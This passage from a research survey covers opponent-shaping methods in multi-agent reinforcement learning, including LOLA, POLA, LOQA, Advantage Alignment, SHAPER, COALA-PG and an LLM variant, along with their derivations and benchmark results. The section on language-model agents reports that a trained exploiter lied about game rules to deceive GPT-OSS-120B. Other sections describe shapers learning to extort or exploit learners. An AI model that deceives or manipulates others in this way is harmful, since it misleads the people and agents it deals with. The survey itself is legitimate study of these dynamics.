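| LOLA, neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
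| LOLA, transformed parameters | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Outer POLA, separate parameters | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Outer POLA, neural network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Outer POLA, transformed parameters | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.18 |

LOLA learns perfect tit-for-tat with separate parameters, but usually defects with a neural network. With transformed parameters, it learns a policy that cooperates only after being exploited. Two such agents never reach that situation, because both start by defecting and continue to defect. The returns were exact, so sampling noise can't explain these results.

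The neural network result depends on the payoffs. In these experiments, each cooperator gives up 1 and produces a benefit f that the two players share equally. The original game corresponds to f = 4/3. After mutual cooperation, LOLA agents with neural networks cooperated again 3% of the time at f = 1.1 and 97% of the time at f = 1.6.

### POLA's proximal objective

Proximal LOLA, or POLA, starts from another way of describing a gradient step. A step of size α on a loss L leads to the parameters θ″ that minimise

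∇L(θ)·(θ″ − θ) + ‖θ″ − θ‖² / 2α

The first part rewards a predicted fall in the loss, and the second penalises distance from the present parameters. That distance depends on the parameterisation. POLA instead penalises the difference in behaviour between the old and the new policy, and it uses the actual loss in place of the linear prediction. Agent 1 chooses the θ₁″ that minimises

L₁(θ₁″, θ₂′) + β_out D(π₁, π₁″)

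where π₁ and π₁″ are its old and new policies. The divergence D measures how differently two policies choose their moves. The opponent's anticipated parameters θ₂′ are those that minimise

L₂(θ₁″, θ₂″) + β_in D(π₂, π₂″)

over θ₂″. Since θ₂′ depends on θ₁″, agent 1 still takes its influence on the opponent's learning into account. A larger β means a smaller step, so β_in plays the part of an inverse look-ahead rate.

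The two expressions depend on the parameters only through the policies. So if each minimum is unique, two agents that behave alike before the update will also behave alike after it, even if they parameterize their policies differently.

Finding the exact minimum is usually impossible, so the paper uses two approximations. Outer POLA assumes the opponent takes an ordinary gradient step and solves only agent 1's problem, using repeated small steps. As the table shows, it learns reciprocity with all three parameterisations, though its neural network agents still cooperate 45% of the time after being exploited. POLA-DiCE works with sampled episodes, taking a fixed number of gradient steps on both problems and estimating the gradients with Loaded DiCE.

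A separate test varied only the agent's model of its opponent, while its own policy had separate parameters. LOLA agents learned reciprocity easily with a neural network model but mostly defected with a transformed model. POLA agents learned reciprocity with every model. LOLA therefore had more trouble when the neural network was its own policy than when it was its model of the opponent. The paper suggests that this is because the opponent's anticipated step is usually a simple move towards defection, whereas learning to reciprocate requires the second derivatives.

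### POLA in larger games

The first test of POLA-DiCE was a prisoner's dilemma in which recurrent networks could respond to the whole history of play. LOLA-DiCE pairs sometimes learned to reciprocate but often ended in permanent defection. POLA-DiCE agents almost always cooperated with each other, and defected with high probability against an opponent that always defects. Using a fitted model of the opponent instead of its actual parameters made little difference.

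In the Coin Game, LOLA-DiCE agents quickly learned to defect and then became unstable. Trying eight look-ahead rates and several other settings did not improve their results. POLA agents came close to the best possible average of one third of a point per step, and did slightly worse with opponent modelling. The experiment does not exactly repeat the 2018 one, because it used larger networks, shorter episodes and LOLA-DiCE as the learning rule.

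POLA is also sensitive to some of its hyperparameters. In the prisoner's dilemma with full history, its results depended more on β_in and the anticipated opponent's step size than on β_out.

POLA also needs many episodes. In these experiments, each complete POLA update took 200 outer steps. Each outer step used two batches to predict the opponent's learning and one to adjust the agent's own policy, with 2,000 episodes per batch, for a total of 1.2 million episodes per update. The published comparison is based on outer steps, and by that measure POLA used only one and a half times as many episodes as LOLA-DiCE. A single Coin Game run took about a day on one GPU. With opponent modelling, the agents played another 400,000 episodes between updates to fit their models. Reusing the same episodes for several of the agent's own steps was meant to reduce the number needed, but the agents then learned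 reciprocity much less consistently.

POLA-DiCE also estimates second derivatives, yet it learns to cooperate in the Coin Game with the same batch size at which LOLA-DiCE failed. Noise in these estimates therefore does not always prevent cooperation in that game, and sensitivity to parameterisation probably explains part of LOLA's failure.

### The evidence on scaling

Lu and colleagues left LOLA out of their Coin Game experiments because of a result reported in *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (2021). That paper used a simplified version of the game in which both agents tried to maximise the sum of their rewards. LOLA-DiCE had not learned to cooperate after 200 iterations, and the paper attributes this to the inefficiency of estimating the opponent's gradients. Independent agents trained with PPO learned to cooperate quickly.

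This is weak evidence about shaping. When both agents have the same goal, neither needs to give the other an incentive to cooperate, so the test mainly measures how fast and reliably an algorithm learns. Two other methods in the experiment, Meta-PG and Meta-MAPG, had no training opponents in this task, so they reduced to plain policy gradients. They learned to take coins of either colour and scored a total of zero. LOLA-DiCE also relies on the basic policy gradient, so its trouble may lie partly there and not only in its estimates of second derivatives.

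The report has nevertheless influenced later comparisons. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) also cites it as the reason for excluding LOLA-DiCE from the Coin Game. The POLA experiments are better evidence against the claim that LOLA scales, because they kept the conflict of interest and tried many settings. The agents defected in two games with recurrent networks, and the same failure occurred in the memory-one experiments, which used no sampling.

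The formula applies to policies of any size, and sampled LOLA works for policies with five parameters. For larger policies, its main positive result comes from the Coin Game code with the bugs. POLA recovers cooperation in the Coin Game but needs a lot of simulated play. Later methods such as LOQA and Advantage Alignment avoid the second derivative.

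## Shaping through value estimates: LOQA and Advantage Alignment

A LOLA agent predicts its opponent's next gradient step. Agents that use LOQA or Advantage Alignment instead predict how likely the opponent is to choose each move, given what the move is worth to the opponent. An agent can change what a move is worth by changing how it replies, so it can still shape the opponent but needs only first derivatives to do so.

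### The LOQA gradient

LOQA stands for Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, start from the opponent's action value Q₂(s, b), the return agent 2 can expect if it makes move b in situation s and both agents then follow their present policies. They assume that agent 2 chooses its moves with probabilities

π̂₂(b | s) = exp Q₂(s, b) / Σ exp Q₂(s, b′)

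where the sum runs over all of agent 2's possible moves. A move worth one point more than another is then about 2.7 times as likely.

In an ordinary policy gradient, an agent multiplies the score of each of its own moves by its advantage in that round, A¹ₜ. Under LOQA's assumption, agent 2's moves also depend on θ₁, so they contribute a score too:

∇₁V₁ = E[Σₜ A¹ₜ (∇₁ log π₁(aₜ) + ∇₁ log π̂₂(bₜ))]

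The moves of agents 1 and 2 in round t are aₜ and bₜ. The second score is LOQA's shaping term. Differentiating the logarithm of π̂₂ gives

∇₁ log π̂₂(bₜ) = ∇₁Q₂(bₜ) − Σ π̂₂(b) ∇₁Q₂(b)

The remaining term, ∇₁Q₂, is the effect of agent 1's policy on agent 2's return. It is a policy gradient in which agent 1 multiplies agent 2's later rewards, rather than its own, by the scores of the moves agent 1 makes in between.

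LOLA needs a second derivative because its model of the opponent's response, ∇₂V₂, is already a derivative. In LOQA, the response depends on Q₂, which is a return, so one differentiation is enough. The opponent's parameters θ₂ do not appear, so the update doesn't depend on how the opponent parameterises its policy. The agent still needs the opponent's rewards to estimate Q₂.

In practice, agent 1 uses the return agent 2 received as the value of the move agent 2 played, and takes the values of the other moves from a neural network. It can differentiate only the value of the played move, so the shaping score becomes (1 − π̂₂(bₜ)) ∇₁Q₂(bₜ).

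The earlier example of a shaper with reciprocity r shows how LOQA differs from LOLA. Each cooperation gains the partner 2r − 1, so LOQA's assumption implies that the partner cooperates with probability q = 1/(1 + exp(1 − 2r)). The full LOQA gradient on r is

−q + 2q(1 − q)(2 − r)

Unlike LOLA's shaping term in that example, LOQA's fades as q approaches 1. The gradient is zero at r ≈ 0.72, where the partner cooperates 61% of the time. The shaper earns −1.22 and the partner −1.73, so the shaper's gain over mutual defection is almost three times the partner's. LOQA therefore does not inherently favor an equal split. As with LOLA, reaching one depends on training against partners that also reciprocate.

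### LOQA's results

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, LOQA agents with memory-one policies learned something close to tit-for-tat in about 15 minutes on one GPU. Their probabilities of cooperating did not reach 0 or 1. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest this is partly because agents that have learned to cooperate rarely see a defection, so their tendency to retaliate weakens.

In the Coin Game on the usual three-by-three grid, two LOQA agents averaged 0.3 each, compared with 0.35 for two unconditional cooperators. Against an opponent that always defects, they averaged −0.05, about the same as POLA's −0.03. Training took two hours, while POLA took eight on the same type of GPU. (An appendix gives 15 minutes for LOQA, with smaller batches.)

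Larger grids are harder because retaliating for a stolen coin takes more steps and is less likely to be discovered through random play. To pass the threshold set by Aghajohari and colleagues, agents must cooperate with copies of themselves and resist an opponent that always defects. All three LOQA runs passed on grids up to six by six, and two of three passed on seven by seven. No POLA or M-FOS run passed on any grid larger than three by three. POLA had up to ten hours per run and LOQA had two. The comparison still somewhat favours LOQA, because it got larger batches while the other methods kept their published settings on every grid.

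### From LOQA to a modified advantage

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) simplify LOQA in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reducing the shaping term to a correction to the agent's advantage. They assume that each agent learns to maximise its own return and chooses moves with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where β sets how strongly it responds to differences in value.

They first drop the normalising sum from the derivative of log π̂₂. This changes nothing on average, because the sum is the same whichever move agent 2 makes and agent 1's advantage averages zero over those moves. The shaping term is now β times the average of Σₖ A¹ₖ ∇₁Q₂(bₖ). Next they write ∇₁Q₂ as a policy gradient over the rounds after k, using agent 2's advantages. Each pair of an earlier round k and a later round t then contributes the product A¹ₖA²ₜ, multiplied by the score of agent 1's move in round t. Collecting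 all the terms for round t gives

A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ (Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) A²ₜ

The agent then runs an ordinary policy-gradient method with A* in place of its own advantage.

The product leads to reciprocity. If agent 2's earlier moves were good for agent 1, agent 1 becomes more likely to make moves that benefit agent 2 now, which rewards agent 2 for the earlier ones. If they were bad for agent 1, it becomes more likely to make moves that hurt agent 2.

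Suppose β = 1 and γ = 0.9, there has been one earlier round with an advantage of +1 or −1 for agent 1, and a move that helps agent 2 by 1 costs agent 1 half a point. The shaping term is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in size:

| Agent 1's past advantage | Agent 2's present advantage | Agent 1's own advantage | Shaping term | A* | Agent 1's move becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | −0.5 | +0.81 | +0.31 | likelier |
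| +1 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.81 | −0.31 | less likely |
| −1 | +1 | −0.5 | −0.81 | −1.31 | less likely |
| −1 | −1 | +0.5 | +0.81 | +1.31 | likelier |

A naive learner would follow only its own advantage and learn to hurt agent 2 in every case. With the shaping term, agent 1 learns to help agent 2 after a good round and to hurt it after a bad one.

LOQA's shaping term differs from Advantage Alignment's only by the factor 1 − π̂₂(bₖ), which comes from differentiating a single action value. Duque and colleagues also present a theorem that LOLA is a form of Advantage Alignment. But the formula for LOLA in their proof omits the shaping term and contains only the anticipation term, which Foerster and colleagues had dropped. The two methods are probably still related, because if each of agent 2's moves has its own parameter, LOLA's shaping term also multiplies agent 1's gain from an earlier move of agent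 2 by agent 2's later rewards.

Another theorem states that the extra term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, where every action the agents play has zero advantage. This gives Advantage Alignment a stability that LOLA lacks. But mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so the term does not push agents out of it once they have settled there. Whether they cooperate depends on what happens earlier in training.

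LOQA and Advantage Alignment account only for the agent's replies in later rounds, and ignore how its present move affects the value of the opponent's present move. Their shaping term is therefore zero in one-round Chicken, unlike LOLA's.

### Results with two players and with seven

Advantage Alignment agents that remember the whole history of play learned a policy close to tit-for-tat in a 16-round prisoner's dilemma. In the Coin Game they performed much like LOQA agents. They cooperated with each other and with an unconditional cooperator, and an unconditional defector could not exploit them.

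LOQA requires a finite list of moves, but Advantage Alignment also works when moves are continuous. Duque and colleagues tested this in a negotiation game where two agents simultaneously bid for items that are worth more to one than to the other. Naive agents trained with PPO bid high for everything, which wastes value. PPO agents trained on the sum of both rewards shared well with each other but let naive agents exploit them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation by agents that always bid high. But training was unstable, and the published results use the best checkpoint of each run instead of the last.

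With more than two players, the formula replaces A²ₜ with the sum of all the other players' advantages. After a loss, the extra term therefore favours moves that hurt any of the others, even players who did not cause the loss.

The main test with many players was Commons Harvest, in which seven agents eat apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Each agent sees a small part of the scene as raw pixels. In the evaluation, five copies of the trained agent played with two greedy agents. On a scale where random play scores 0, the best of ten Advantage Alignment runs scored 1.63, and no other method scored above 0.94. Because 1.63 is the best run's score, it doesn't show how reliably training succeeds.

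The winning agents, trained with β = 1, guarded their own bushes, ate with moderate restraint, and drove off intruders with the game's beam. At β = 0.5, agents became greedy in most runs. At β = 2, agents in most runs learned a rotation that preserved the bushes and gave the highest total return when everyone followed it, but greedy agents exploited it. Raising β therefore made agents more cooperative but, past some point, easier to exploit.

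### A climate-investment simulation

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied the many-player formula to InvestESG, a simulation of companies and investors over 100 years. Each company decides how much capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and the benefit goes to all of them. Investors decide which companies to fund. By default there are five companies and three investors.

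With the original settings, agents that cared only about profit ended up with about the same total wealth as agents with a strong incentive to fund mitigation, so the game was not much of a dilemma. The researchers proved, for a simplified version, that a dilemma exists only when mitigation is effective enough to pay off for the group but not for a single company. To create one in the full simulation, they made mitigation 70 times as effective.

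In this modified game, Advantage Alignment agents finished with more total wealth than any of the PPO agents and spread capital more evenly across companies. With more than two companies and two investors, PPO agents trained on summed rewards no longer found the best outcome, while Advantage Alignment still found it with ten agents in total.

It is less clear that shaping produced this gain. The selfish PPO agents spent more on mitigation than the Advantage Alignment agents, although selfish agents in this kind of dilemma would be expected to spend too little. The Advantage Alignment agents reached the same final climate risk by spending at the right moments, so the gain seems to come from better timing and coordination rather than from overcoming free-riding. The Advantage Alignment companies also shared one set of parameters, as did the investors, while the PPO agents did not because sharing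 made them perform worse. All agents in a run used the same method, so the study does not test whether a selfish company could exploit the others.

Duque and colleagues offer an explanation for the cooperation that has little to do with influencing opponents. An agent estimates its advantages with a value network, which lags behind while the policy improves. Early in training, rounds tend to go better than the network predicts, so the sum of past advantages is positive on average. The agent then gives positive weight to everyone else's gains, much as if it were training on summed rewards. The bias disappears once the network catches up, but by then it may have moved the agents away from mutual defection.

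### Language-model agents

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used Advantage Alignment to train language models, whose billions of parameters make LOLA impractical. Instead of using a value network, they ran several games with the same random events and compared each return with the average of the others. These advantages average zero, so the lagging-network explanation does not apply, yet the agents still learned to cooperate. In half the training games, an agent played an earlier version of itself.

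All three games last ten rounds:

- **Iterated prisoner's dilemma:** the moves have neutral labels, so that the model is less likely to recognise the game. Mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1.
- **Split No-Comm:** two players bid for hats, books and balls. Both know what each item is worth to each player.
- **Trust-and-Split:** each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange one message each, then bid for the coins.

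Ordinary reinforcement learning made models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families greedy in every game. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands and then tried to take all the coins. Pairs of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, averaged 2.96 in the prisoner's dilemma when trained with Advantage Alignment. Without the shaping term, they earned 1.0, the payoff for mutual defection.

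The next table gives payoffs per round in the other two games, averaged over eight training runs, with the first-named player's payoff first. In Trust-and-Split, the greedy players are naive learners and the cooperators are agents trained on summed rewards.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy players | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
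| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy player | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Cooperator and greedy player | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |

The trained agents lose little to greedy players, but they take advantage of cooperators. In Trust-and-Split, a cooperator earned 37.1 against them, compared with 49.9 against another cooperator. The agents took the larger share, though the cooperator still earned well above what two greedy players get.

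Piche and colleagues also trained exploiters, which were naive learners facing one frozen opponent in Trust-and-Split. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, running with low reasoning effort, began to do worse after its exploiter had trained for about 50 steps. The exploiter sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and bid less. An exploiter also beat GPT-5 nano in a single run. Against frozen Advantage Alignment agents, the exploiters found no strategy better than cooperating.

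Like the tree search in *Best Response Shaping*, this test evaluates a finished policy, not the learning rule that produced it. The result also depends on how well the exploiter searches, so a naive learner's failure to find a profitable deception is evidence, but not proof, that none exists.

In Trust-and-Split, two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and Split No-Comm had a similar share of failures. All three attempts to train another model, Olmo3 7B, ended in malformed text. A large β caused a different problem. Agents could increase the shaping term by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative advantages is positive.

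### Opponents that do not fit the model

During training, both methods assume that an opponent becomes more likely to make a move as that move becomes more valuable to it. Aghajohari and colleagues acknowledge that LOQA cannot shape an opponent that does not behave this way.

How much the mistake costs depends on the opponent. In the example with reciprocity r, the average gradient for Advantage Alignment is

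−q + 2βq(1 − q)(2 − r)

where q is now the opponent's actual rate of cooperation. If the opponent always cooperates, q(1 − q) is zero and the shaping term disappears. The agent then learns to defect, which is its best reply, unlike a LOLA agent with a high look-ahead rate. The shaping term also disappears against constant defection.

The agent loses more against a random opponent. If the opponent cooperates half the time whatever happens, and β = 1, the gradient is (1 − r)/2, so the agent raises r all the way to 1. It then loses half a point per round by returning cooperation it would have received anyway.

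A trained agent no longer uses the assumption. Its policy reacts to what the other player does, which is why agents trained only against versions of themselves can cope with constant defection. Against other learners, the outcome can depend on the game. A later revision of *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested LOQA against an agent that reasons about its opponent's reasoning. In iterated Chicken, that agent beat an older adaptive learner but clashed with LOQA.

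The LOQA and Advantage Alignment papers evaluate policies after training, so neither tests its method against an opponent that is still learning, as M-FOS was tested against LOLA. Lee and colleagues' 2026 tournament could have provided such a test, but they left out both methods after mostly failing to reproduce the methods' prisoner's dilemma results.

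## Learning-aware policy gradients without higher derivatives

LOQA and Advantage Alignment avoid second derivatives by estimating what each move is worth to the opponent. M-FOS avoids them by playing against a learner for many episodes and training on the total reward. The later methods SHAPER, COALA-PG and ShapeLLM extend this approach to larger policies. They don't need the learner's parameters or a formula for its updates, because the agent's influence on the learner shows up in the rewards of later episodes. Work on these methods led to an explanation of how agents that exploit learners can end up cooperating with each other.

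### SHAPER

Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, replaced M-FOS's two networks with a single recurrent network, SHAPER. Agents usually clear a recurrent network's memory, its hidden state, after each episode, but SHAPER keeps it for a whole trial, a run of episodes against one learner. Its moves can therefore depend on what the learner just did and on how the learner has changed since the trial began.

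The learner updates after every episode, while SHAPER's weights change only between trials. Khan and colleagues trained SHAPER with evolution strategies, which test many randomly altered copies of a network and move its weights towards the copies that earned the most reward. They then froze the network and tested it against new naive learners trained with PPO.

The table gives average payoffs per round for the matrix games and per episode for the grid games, with the shaper's payoff first. Good Shepherd is the method of Balaguer and colleagues, and here its memory covers at most the last round.

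| Shaper | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Prisoner's dilemma on a grid | Coin Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | −0.1, −2.8 | 0.9, −0.9 | 22.44, 21.49 | 4.63, −3.35 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 0.8, −0.8 | 15.49, 23.88 | 3.13, 2.27 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 0.0, 0.0 | 16.16, 24.35 | 5.44, −4.17 |
| None (two naive learners) | −2.0, −2.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 5.56, 5.56 | 0.47, 0.26 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, these averages imply that the learner cooperated in almost every round, while SHAPER cooperated in about one round in ten. The learner would have done better by always defecting.

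The grid version had the opposite effect on the learner. Players see only part of an eight-by-eight grid, where they collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When one player hits the other with a beam, both receive prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and the mix of coins each has collected sets its probability of cooperating. In the first 20 episodes, SHAPER picks up nearly all the coins, especially the "defect" ones. The learner is left with "cooperate" coins, earns some reward with them and comes to prefer them. SHAPER influences the learner by limiting which coins it can collect, which is not possible in the matrix games.

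The learner earned almost four times what it would have earned against another naive learner. When it had longer to adapt, it slightly outscored SHAPER, by 22.40 to 21.94. M-FOS and Good Shepherd also raised the learner's score, but they earned much less than it did.

Two further tests show how SHAPER uses its memory across episodes. In the first, the learner stopped updating after two episodes of the prisoner's dilemma. SHAPER detected this and switched to defection, earning −0.8, while a version that cleared its memory between episodes earned −1.25. The second test used matching pennies. With episodes of only two rounds, SHAPER won 0.5 per round with the memory and 0 without it. With episodes of 100 rounds, the memory made no difference because SHAPER could infer the learner's current policy within a single episode.

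### A problem with the Coin Game

Good Shepherd did better than SHAPER in the Coin Game despite having almost no memory. Khan and colleagues explain that an agent can often tell from the board what the players have just done. For example, if both players and a coin are on the same square, the players almost certainly just went for the same coin, so at least one of them was going for a coin of the other's colour. An agent can therefore punish defection without remembering it.

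They also found that an experienced agent could stop a beginner from learning at all by reaching every coin first. Giving each player a view centred on its own position fixed this. These problems weaken the Coin Game as evidence that a method can handle long sequences of actions, although the game still has a conflict of interest and policies too large for exact calculation.

### The COALA-PG estimator

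In the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS earned 15.49 when Khan and colleagues trained it with evolution strategies but only 7.42 with PPO. They concluded that only evolutionary training works in games with such long horizons. Meulemans and colleagues found a flaw in the policy-gradient version of M-FOS that may account for part of the difference.

A naive learner usually plays a batch of B games in parallel and makes one update from all of them. Changing a move in one game immediately changes the shaper's reward in that game. It also shifts the learner's update, but only by about 1/B as much as the same change in every game would. The shifted update affects all B games in every later episode, so the shaper has to weigh the full effect on one game against a small effect on many.

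Meulemans and colleagues' method, COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), weighs them correctly. Its gradient is

∇J = E[Σ ∇ log π(a | h) · (G + F) / B]

The sum runs over all the shaper's moves in all B games. Here a is a move and h is everything the shaper has seen in that game so far, including earlier episodes. G is the reward the shaper still collects in that game during the current episode, and F is its total reward in all B games during all later episodes.

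The version of M-FOS in Lu and colleagues' published code uses G + F/B instead. It divides the later rewards by the number of games but not the current ones. An example shows how much this matters. Suppose B is 16 and a defection gains the shaper 1 point now. If the shaper defected in all 16 games, the learner's reaction would later cost it 3 points in each game. A single defection then costs 3/16 of a point in each of 16 games, or 3 points in total:

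- COALA-PG gives the defection a weight of (1 − 3)/16 = −0.125, so the shaper becomes less likely to defect.
- M-FOS gives it a weight of 1 − 3/16 = +0.81, so the shaper becomes more likely to defect.

With larger batches, the later loss of reward almost disappears from the M-FOS gradient. A plain policy gradient that treats each game separately has the same problem, because it includes that loss in only one game. The two methods performed the same in the experiments.

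The proof that COALA-PG is unbiased treats the learner as part of the shaper's environment. The learner's parameters are a hidden part of the environment's state, and its updates are part of how the environment changes, including the noise from small batches. Shaping is then an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with one agent, so the standard policy gradient applies. That gradient multiplies each move's score by all later rewards in all games. Rewards from the other games in the current episode can be dropped because the move cannot affect them until the learner updates, and what remains is the formula above. (The proof applies to the formula. Most of the experiments put it into PPO, which adds approximations of its own.)

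LOLA-DiCE needs higher derivatives because it differentiates through the learner's expected step. COALA-PG instead measures how the shaper's actions change the data the learner trains on, while the learner takes its own noisy steps. Meulemans and colleagues proved that COALA-PG estimates the gradient of an objective much like LOLA's when the shaper's policy depends only on the current episode and the simulated learners start from the other agents' current parameters. Unlike LOLA's, this objective includes the rewards during the learner's updates as well as those after the last one.

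COALA-PG needs a lot of data. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, each update of a shaper used 16 parallel games of 20 episodes against each of 128 opponents, or about 41,000 episodes in total. Training took 3,000 updates. The shaper must also observe many learners from the start of their training, which is seldom realistic outside a simulation.

### What COALA-PG agents learn

Meulemans and colleagues added two points to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma table used so far, so mutual defection gives each player 0 and mutual cooperation gives each player 1. When trained only against naive learners, COALA-PG agents rarely defected at first, then exploited the learners' cooperation towards the end of the 20 episodes. M-FOS agents defected from the start and received less reward.

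In a second experiment, three quarters of the opponents were naive learners and the rest were other shapers. The agents had to infer from play which kind they were facing. COALA-PG agents learned to extort the naive learners and cooperate with each other, whereas M-FOS agents defected against each other. When COALA-PG and M-FOS agents trained together in such a mixture, both cooperated, and Meulemans and colleagues reported average rewards of 0.850 and 0.853. Both types therefore learned to cooperate even though only one had a correct gradient.

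These results are consistent with M-FOS's earlier success in the matrix games, where Lu and colleagues calculated returns exactly, so the problem with batches did not arise. That problem therefore can't explain why the PPO version of M-FOS failed to exploit LOLA.

LOLA-DiCE also learned to cooperate in this game with the same type of recurrent network. But in the earlier POLA experiments, LOLA-DiCE pairs with recurrent networks often ended in permanent defection. Whether LOLA works with such networks seems to depend on the set-up.

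The larger dilemma was CleanUp-lite, in which two players share an orchard and a river. Apples grow only while the river is fairly clean. Cleaning takes time and earns no reward, so each player would rather leave it to the other. Players can also zap each other, which freezes the player hit for five steps.

Against naive learners, COALA-PG agents earned more than the other shapers did. They took advantage of the learners by getting them to do more of the cleaning, and they also got them to zap less. The learners still earned more than they did against the other shapers, because there were more apples for both. In a mixed group, COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more evenly with each other and zapped less than agents trained with the other methods.

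Meulemans and colleagues did not test COALA-PG against LOLA, because they considered the match unfair. COALA-PG would train on many complete runs of LOLA's learning, but LOLA would have no access to COALA-PG's slower updates. They expect COALA-PG would extort LOLA much as it extorts a naive learner.

### How extortion can lead to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues explain cooperation between shapers in three steps, which they tested with exact returns in the prisoner's dilemma.

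First, a shaper that trains against naive learners learns to extort them. This happened even when the shaper started by always defecting. The learned policies were close but not identical to Press and Dyson's extortionate strategies, because they also had to get the learner to cooperate quickly.

Second, two extortioners that train against each other become cooperative. The simplified model shows why. An extortioner there has no unconditional cooperation (b = 0) and a reciprocity r above one half, which makes cooperating worthwhile for another extortioner as well as for a naive learner. The gradient of agent 1's payoff with respect to b₁ is

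(2r₂ − 1) / (1 − r₁r₂)

If neither agent reciprocates, this is −1, so unconditional cooperation does not benefit the agent. If two extortioners both have r = 0.8, it is +1.67. They begin in mutual defection, since neither cooperates unless the other does, but each gains by sometimes cooperating after a defection. An unconditional defector would not give its partner this incentive. If both extortioners raise b to 0.1, they cooperate in half of all rounds, and at b = 0.2 they cooperate in all of them.

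Third, in a mixed population, naive learners give each shaper an incentive to move from defection to extortion, and other shapers give it an incentive to move from extortion to cooperation. In the experiments, shapers in mixed groups cooperated with each other even when they started out almost always defecting. Shapers that trained only with other shapers remained in mutual defection. None of them could observe an opponent learning, so they never learned that reciprocity can change an opponent's behavior.

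Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium in the mixed group either, because a shaper that deviates from it can shape naive learners faster. The policies that replaced it still cooperated fully with each other.

An experiment with LOLA supports this explanation. Pairs of LOLA agents that use many look-ahead steps lack the second pressure, which comes from playing against the other agent's current policy. When Meulemans and colleagues added this missing gradient to the LOLA update, the agents' rewards rose.

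### Cooperation without separate naive learners

COALA-PG still requires a class of naive learners that update quickly while the shaper updates slowly. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, removed this distinction. Their agents are recurrent networks that play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in the COALA-PG experiments. Each agent plays half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed memory-one strategy whose five probabilities are drawn at random. The agent isn't told which kind of opponent it has.

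Weis and colleagues trained agents with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy-gradient method in which each agent treats the others as part of its environment, and with their own method, predictive policy improvement (PPI). A PPI agent trains a network to predict the whole course of a game, including its own moves. Before each move, it simulates the next 15 rounds with this network and shifts its predicted choice slightly towards the move with the higher simulated return. It then retrains the network on the games it has played.

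Neither method differentiates through an opponent's update or models its learning. Even so, both A2C and PPI agents learned to cooperate with each other. Two changes to the set-up made them defect instead:

- **Revealing the opponent:** at the start of each game, the agent received the fixed strategy's probabilities, or a signal that it was facing another learner.
- **Removing the fixed strategies:** the agents trained only against another learner. (For PPI, random moves also replaced the games between fixed strategies used in its initial training.)

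The proposed explanation is that varied opponents force agents to adapt during a game. Few random strategies reciprocate enough to make cooperation worthwhile, so an agent has to find out whether its opponent does. This adaptation has the same role as a naive learner's updates in COALA-PG, and it leaves the agent open to extortion. Each agent is therefore a naive learner within a game and a shaper across training updates.

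Weis and colleagues tested the stages separately. A PPI agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to find the best reply to each one within a game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. When they trained two such extortioners against each other, the pair learned to cooperate.

The last stage was less reliable with A2C. Pairs of A2C extortioners moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to defection, which Weis and colleagues attributed to unstable training. The A2C extortioners had also been harsher, earning about 1.25 per round from their frozen opponent, compared with about 0.9 for PPI. The A2C agents' irregular play suggested a complicated strategy aimed at one opponent, while the PPI agents' policy looked more like ordinary extortion.

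The two changes that led to defection don't prove that extortion causes cooperation. An agent that knows it is facing another learner can keep a separate policy for those games, and that policy then develops as if the fixed strategies did not exist. So both changes stop what agents learn against fixed strategies from affecting how they play against other learners. Perhaps agents normally cooperate with each other because they can't distinguish another learner from a fixed reciprocator. The staged PPI experiment is better evidence for the extortion explanation because it produced each step separately.

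### ShapeLLM

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (October 2025) adapts SHAPER to language models. The transformers behind these models have no hidden state to carry from one episode to the next, so the adapted method, ShapeLLM, puts the memory in the prompt. Before each move, the shaper's prompt contains the rules, the last pair of moves and a running count of how often each outcome has occurred in the trial.

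Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, and chose each move by producing a single token, such as C or D. A trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds, played in five parallel games. The naive learner saw only the rules and the last pair of moves. Both players updated with PPO, the naive learner after each episode and the shaper after each trial.

After training, each pair played 100 games. These are the average payoffs per round:

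| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
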